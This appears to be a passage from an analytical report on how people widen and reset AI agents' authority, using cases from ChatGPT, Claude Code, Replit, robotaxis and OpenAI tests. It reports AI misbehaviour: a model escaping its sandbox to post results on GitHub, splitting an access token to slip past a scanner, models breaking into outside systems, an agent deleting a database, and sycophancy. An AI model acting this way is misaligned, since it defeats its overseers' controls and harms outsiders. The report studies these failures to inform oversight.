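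Participants in the same experiment changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, which is evidence against the idea that people learn too quickly from success. With a uniform prior, one correct answer should raise the expected accuracy from 50% to 67%, while a person who moved half as far would stop at about 58%. But participants saw the correct answer after every question, whereas someone who has stopped checking an agent gets no such feedback.

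In the DoubleAgents study, ten people used the seminar agent for an hour on each of two days, with simulated speakers. Their reported reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it send emails unsupervised rose from about 3 to 4.3, but did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. Some of this increase was surely justified, because the agent had learned from users' corrections and its drafts needed fewer edits. When Long and colleagues then tried the system on three real events, the organisers still approved every action.

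In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found that people make such distinctions between tasks from the start. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each on a five-point scale.

| Task | Trust | Wish to approve first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
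| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

An error in the assignment check could have been the most serious, but the students could verify the agent's answer before acting on it, whereas they could not take back an email. All 20 said they were concerned that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who had told it to send the email. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, when a user is unhappy with what the agent did without permission, even if it did the job well. The email task also had the lowest success score, so quality may explain part of the lower trust.

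These results are consistent if people carry over a general impression of how capable an agent is but decide separately which actions it may take alone. The students' caution about sending emails was sensible, but each student used the agent for only one session of about 45 minutes, so the study cannot show whether that caution would last through months of good emails. DoubleAgents users became more comfortable, which suggests that the caution might not last for routine messages.

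### Competition and adoption targets

Competition strengthens the pressure to save time and money. Barkett and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. After Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified the 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modified aircraft included MCAS, software originally meant to push the nose down only in rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

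Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are racing each other, as the United States and China are. Employees who want to delay a release then have to prove that it is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe. Several safety researchers who left AI companies have said that their employers put products first. But competition doesn't always prevent delays. OpenAI delayed Astra and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after the Hugging Face breach.

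The paper acknowledges that its evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. It proposes to test this by tracking changes in companies' safety policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are normalising risk. This is a good test, though it can be hard to tell what prompted a change when a company receives safety information and faces a rival's launch in the same week.

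Individual workers compete too. One student interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". Employers can add to this pressure. *AI common sense*, an April 2026 column in Internal Auditor, says that senior managers often impose AI tools, and that basic controls fall away as organisations hurry to show they are keeping up. The column is one writer's opinion, so it does not show how common the practice is.

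An adoption target could be especially harmful if it measures how much people use AI but not whether the work suits it. Suppose the shoe shop's owner wants the assistant to handle 80% of complaints by December, but only 70% are easy. Staff can meet the target only by giving the assistant hard complaints, even if their experience suggests it will handle them badly. The owner would do better to set a target for the total cost of complaints, including the cost of mistakes.

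### When wider authority is justified

Much of the widening may be justified. AI systems have improved quickly, and a limit that suited last year's model may be too strict for this year's. If a new model cuts the shop's rate of wrong refunds from 0.5% to 0.25%, the limit for unchecked refunds should rise from $250 to $500. Barkett and colleagues would still ask for evidence about the new model itself, because they regard earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof".

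People can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that checking moves elsewhere when step-by-step approval stops. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, keep enough evidence to spot trouble while it works, and check the result afterwards. But the paper warns that the agent may itself write the explanation and run the checks that people use to judge its work.

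People can also take authority away too readily. Biswas and colleagues summarise earlier research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who saw a few errors lost more trust than the evidence justified and avoided even algorithms that outperformed the alternative. In another study they describe, a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Their own participants reacted too weakly to both failures and successes, perhaps because they expected some mistakes and saw many results in a row. A single surprising error can be more memorable.

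The manager's calculation suggests a moderate response to a failure. If the assistant fails for the first time after 98 successes, her estimate of the failure rate doubles from 1% to about 2%. A check is then worth about $2 and costs $1, so she should start checking again and continue until she has seen another 99 tasks without a failure. But she has little reason to abandon the assistant if doing the task by hand costs $5. Each checked task costs about $1.10 (ignoring the price of the assistant), which is $1 for the check and an average of ten cents to redo the failures by hand.

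## How limits are found and reset: the cases compared

In most of the seven cases, people widened the AI's authority again within about a year of a failure.

| Case | What had been tested | How authority widened | Who noticed, and how soon | What people could undo | What changed | Widened again? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Skills, safety and user approval, but not sycophancy | Users asked for personal advice | Users, within a weekend | The update, but not decisions people had made on its advice | Rollback, then a sycophancy test | Personal use never stopped |
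| Claude Code | The automated check, on coding actions | Users stopped reading prompts or switched them off | Anthropic, from months of data and an experiment | Most code edits, but not leaked passwords | An automated check replaced many prompts | Yes, as the default in August 2026 |
| Replit, OpenClaw and Muse | For OpenClaw, a small inbox | Users gave agents live data, a real inbox and standing permissions | The users, in Yue's case within minutes | Lemkin's deletion, but not the release of Robb's address | Replit separated its databases, and Meta promised a clearer prompt | Muse reached Britain in November 2026 |
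| Klarna and Commonwealth Bank | Little that either company published | AI took more enquiries, and the companies cut or stopped hiring staff | Klarna's managers after a year, the bank's staff within weeks | The bank's job cuts, but not poor service | Klarna hired a few people, and the bank kept 45 | Yes, at both |
| Robotaxis | Test miles, simulations and closed courses | New areas, hours and roads | Passengers, police and regulators, in hours to months | Software changes, but not injuries | Recalls, suspended permits and a freeway ban | Waymo's did until the ban, Cruise's never |
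| The office shop | A simulated vending machine | Real customers, then bigger budgets | The organisers, usually within days | Nearly everything | Compulsory price checks and newer models | Yes, to a shop with $100,000 |
| OpenAI's tests | The test environment, for known weaknesses | More capable models ran for days with some safeguards off | Hugging Face, within days | Stolen credentials, which people can replace, but not the exposure of data | More monitoring and no live internet, and banks restricted their own agents | Partly, as some research resumed |

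### Recoverability, detection and reach

Three factors account for much of the difference in harm: how far people can undo a fault's effects, how long it lasts before somebody notices, and how many people it reaches at once. If a fault affects *N* people a day at an average cost of *c* each, lasts *T* days, and people can recover a share *r* of the loss, the lasting damage is

*N* × *c* × *T* × (1 − *r*).

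A fault that costs a million people ten cents a day for four days does $400,000 of damage if nobody can recover anything. A fault that costs 1,000 people a dollar a day for 400 days does the same damage, but probably only the brief, widespread fault will make the news. ChatGPT's April 2025 update was closer to that kind, and poor answers to a company's hardest customer enquiries would be closer to the long-running kind. When Replit's agent wiped an entire database, it affected one customer, who noticed and got his data back, although the incident sounds worse than either of the others.

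The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that recoverability should determine how much autonomy companies give their agents. This is a good rule for single actions such as payments and deletions, but mistakes often become harder to undo over time. A shop that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a record its assistant damaged last week but not one it damaged last spring. Similarly, Commonwealth Bank could keep its 45 workers because it reversed its decision before they had left.

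A fault in a widely used system reaches more people, but it can also be found sooner. ChatGPT's flattery lasted only days partly because so many people saw it and could compare examples online. This works only if users can recognise the fault. If the shoe shop's assistant wrongly refuses a customer a refund, that customer has no way of knowing that it refused 500 others.

Even an organisation with complete records can be slow to notice an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The company announced three of these in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. One recorded a break-in from January, about seven months earlier.

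According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, in one of the four tests, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as bad.

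### Five kinds of remedy

The organisations and users responded in five main ways, often combining several.

| What the remedy does | Example | Main cost | How it wears out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restores an earlier state | Replit's rollback | Storage, and any good work done since | Backups go out of date or end up where an agent can delete them |
| Removes access | California's freeway ban | Useful work the system can no longer do | People grant exceptions, and agents find other routes |
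| Requires a person's approval | Claude Code's original prompts | Time and attention | People stop reading |
| Slows expansion | The delayed release of Claude Mythos | Lost revenue, and users who have to wait | Competition shortens the steps |
| Makes failures visible | OpenAI's monitoring of whole tasks | People or models to read the records | Staff get used to alarms, and models get better at avoiding them |

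Restoring an earlier state cannot take back leaked information. OpenAI describes a long-running model of its own that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it, including one from a Claude model. The leak did no obvious harm, but if the model had posted a customer list, closing the submission would not have taken that back either.

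Removing access prevents harm without anyone having to notice it in time, but it also prevents useful work. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. The company therefore learns less about how its models behave online, where many customers will use them. A block may also be incomplete. When a security scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using an access token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it later, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

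A person approving each step might have missed this too, because neither half of the token looks like a password. Approval works best for a few conspicuous actions, such as large payments, because attention is limited. Each new approval rule can therefore weaken the existing ones. If an employee can read 50 drafts a day carefully and has 40 to review, she can handle ten more. If a new rule raises the total to 300, she will read all of them less carefully, including the 40 that mattered most.

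Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a fault affects before someone recognises it, provided each stage lasts long enough. Suppose the shoe shop's new assistant overcharges 1% of its customers, who notice 30 days later when their card statements arrive. Staff spot the pattern after ten complaints. If the assistant serves all 2,000 customers a day, it makes its first ten mistakes in half a day, but it has made about 610 by the time those ten customers complain. If it serves only 100 a day, staff find the fault after 40 days and 40 mistakes.

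If the manager saw no complaints in the first week of the smaller trial and extended it to everyone, the assistant would make about 610 mistakes before staff noticed, as many as with no trial. A two-day rollout, like that of ChatGPT's April 2025 update, can catch only problems that users notice almost immediately.

Longer stages cost money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reprints a defence of Anthropic by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei writes that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, a limited group of partners used them to strengthen their computer security. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Amodei was answering a critic, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice, but any company with a close rival would feel the same pressure to shorten the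 wait.

The other remedies often depend on making failures visible, just as Rasmussen wanted to make boundaries visible, because people cannot roll back a fault they have not seen. But IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic told investors its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. The company also said that models have become better at getting around oversight.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring before it let staff use the long-running model again. It replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. This might have been only a nuisance on a single machine, but the low rating still seems partly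 due to luck.

### Learning by trial and error

Developers who defend gradual release rely on an older argument about risk. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two approaches. With *trial and error*, people accept small dangers to learn how to avoid larger ones. With *trial without error*, they keep a technology out of use until its makers have solved the problems it might cause.

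Wildavsky thought the first approach usually made people safer, because nobody can foresee most problems. He valued *resilience*, the ability to recover and learn from errors, over *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent dangers. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". Anticipation requires knowing what will go wrong, and OpenAI did not know what would go wrong with its long-running model until staff used it.

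Avoiding one risk can also increase another. The website Contemporary Thinkers recounts Wildavsky's example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a regulator bans it, manufacturers may replace it with a chemical that nobody knows much about. Robotaxis raise a similar problem. Proving that a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers takes so many miles that the cars would have to drive most of them on public roads. If regulators waited for that proof before allowing robotaxis, people would keep riding with human drivers.

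The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 was an obvious challenge to this view. Wildavsky (1979) replied in *Trial Without Error* that the accident did not refute him, since mistakes and accidents are part of life. That is true, but it does not help much in deciding which mistakes to risk.

Some evidence from AI companies supports Wildavsky. After two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It could hardly have tested for misuse it had not imagined. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases a principle on this experience, called *iterative deployment*. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any task a person can, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning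 from each one how to make the next one safe.

OpenAI describes holding back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as an example of the old, overcautious approach. Miles Brundage, who worked on that release, disagrees and says the caution was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He seems to be right, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps over several months. A company that releases a system gradually still has to decide how quickly to do it.

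Critics of gradual release object that some failures are irreversible. Wildavsky and Weiner accepted part of this objection in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), writing that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which AI failures are irreversible and whether a developer will foresee them.

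OpenAI's principle works only if the next system resembles the current one. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that its own argument is limited in part because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, a year of safe experience with one model may be poor preparation for its successor. Anthropic also makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, which is sensible because detecting a failure and repairing the damage works only for the reversible ones.

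Outsiders may also be harmed when a company learns its system's limits. Neither Hugging Face, in OpenAI's test, nor the woman under the Cruise car had agreed to take part. Suppose a trial would teach a company something worth $200,000 but has a 5% chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000, which is more than the lesson is worth. But if outsiders bear 80% of the damage, the company's expected loss is only $100,000, so it gains from running the trial.

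Outsiders can also share a trial's benefits. If a trial costs a company $200,000 and produces lessons worth $1 million, but competitors and the public get 90% of that value, the company loses $100,000 by running it. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would discourage trials that harm outsiders, but it would not encourage trials like this one.

Trial and error works best when failures are small and reversible, someone notices them before the next expansion, and the next system is similar to the last. It is also fairer when the people at risk have agreed to take part. Anthropic's office shop nearly met all these conditions, but Cruise's service did not, because its cars could injure people who had never chosen to ride in one.

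But the possibility of irreversible injury does not by itself rule out a trial. Human drivers also cause irreversible injuries, and they cause far more per mile than Waymo's cars do on the city streets where Waymo has the most evidence. A regulator should compare the trial with what people would otherwise do. For OpenAI's hacking tests, the realistic alternative was to run the same test in a more isolated environment, which would have been safer and still let the company learn most of what it wanted to.

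### Whether organisations learn from one another

Often only the organisation that had a failure learns from it. OpenAI began checking releases for sycophancy three years after Anthropic developed a test for it, and PocketOS lost its live database the year after Replit protected its own customers' data.

Embarrassing public incidents get more attention. The break-in at Hugging Face led US banks to restrict their own agents. Anthropic announced its first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted its own, so OpenAI's disclosure may well have prompted Anthropic to search for them.

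Public incident databases are meant to spread such lessons more systematically. But they depend heavily on news reports, so they can easily record a deleted database but may miss a slow decline in customer service, which has no obvious date. News reports also tend to describe the damage better than the cause. An engineer would find it more useful to know what the access token allowed at PocketOS than how much data the company lost.

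Robotaxis have a better reporting system than coding agents, because compulsory crash reports and Waymo's published mileage let outsiders calculate a crash rate. Researchers cannot calculate a failure rate for coding agents without knowing how many tasks the agents carry out.

New state laws will give governments more information about AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours.

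Both time limits start when a developer learns of an incident, so they would not have helped with the break-in that Anthropic took seven months to find. A 72-hour limit might have shortened the 29 days or more between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and telling Australia, but not the weeks it took to notice the breach. Such limits also give companies no reason to search harder for incidents, and may discourage them from searching.

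The duties also cover a narrow range of events. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and the watchdog that spoke to Fortune did not think laws of this kind covered OpenAI's incidents. A report to a state also does not automatically reach other developers. California's summaries will be annual and anonymised. This may protect companies that report honestly, but the summaries may also omit details an engineer would need.

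### What a clean record can show

An organisation that has had no serious accident may have good safeguards, or its AI may never have seriously tested them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) faced this problem when they assessed Anthropic for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

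The reviewers thought this was probably correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for the low risk matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory's safeguards stop either 99% of serious attempts to cause harm or only 50%, and its managers think the two equally likely. If they expect *m* independent attempts in a year and a share *s* gets past the safeguards, the chance of a year without an accident is about e^(−*ms*). After such a year, the managers can use Bayes' rule to work out how confident they should be that their safeguards stop 99% of attempts.

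| Attempts expected in a year | Chance of no accident if safeguards stop 99% | Chance of no accident if safeguards stop 50% | Confidence in the better safeguards after a year without an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 95% | 51% |
| 1 | 99% | 61% | 62% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.7% | 99% |

If the models are too weak to make many serious attempts, a year without an accident raises the managers' confidence in the safeguards only from 50% to 51%. Suppose the next model is more capable and makes ten attempts a year. If the safeguards are poor, the chance of an accident rises from about 5% to more than 99%, and the managers would have had almost no warning from the laboratory's record.

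Anthropic has had a safeguard fail without noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a reader interested in cybersecurity, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (software that screens for dangerous content) for chemical and biological threats. Anyone who judged the classifiers by the absence of an attack would have counted those months as evidence that they worked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi highlights another disclosure, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

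The models' limits may not provide protection for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

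The October review has its own weaknesses. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so it is better evidence about the company's argument than about the models. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the company's feedback did not change any conclusions. The review is critical, which suggests that Anthropic did not abuse this power, but readers might not know about a review that it had blocked.

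Outside reviews can still improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic might also have taken even longer to find the January break-in if it had not been gathering transcripts for METR.

A company can also test a safeguard without waiting for an accident. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed how rarely people refuse a dangerous command, which months of approvals without an incident could not have shown. Such a test is harder to run on a model because the model may recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026) warned in March that this awareness could weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.
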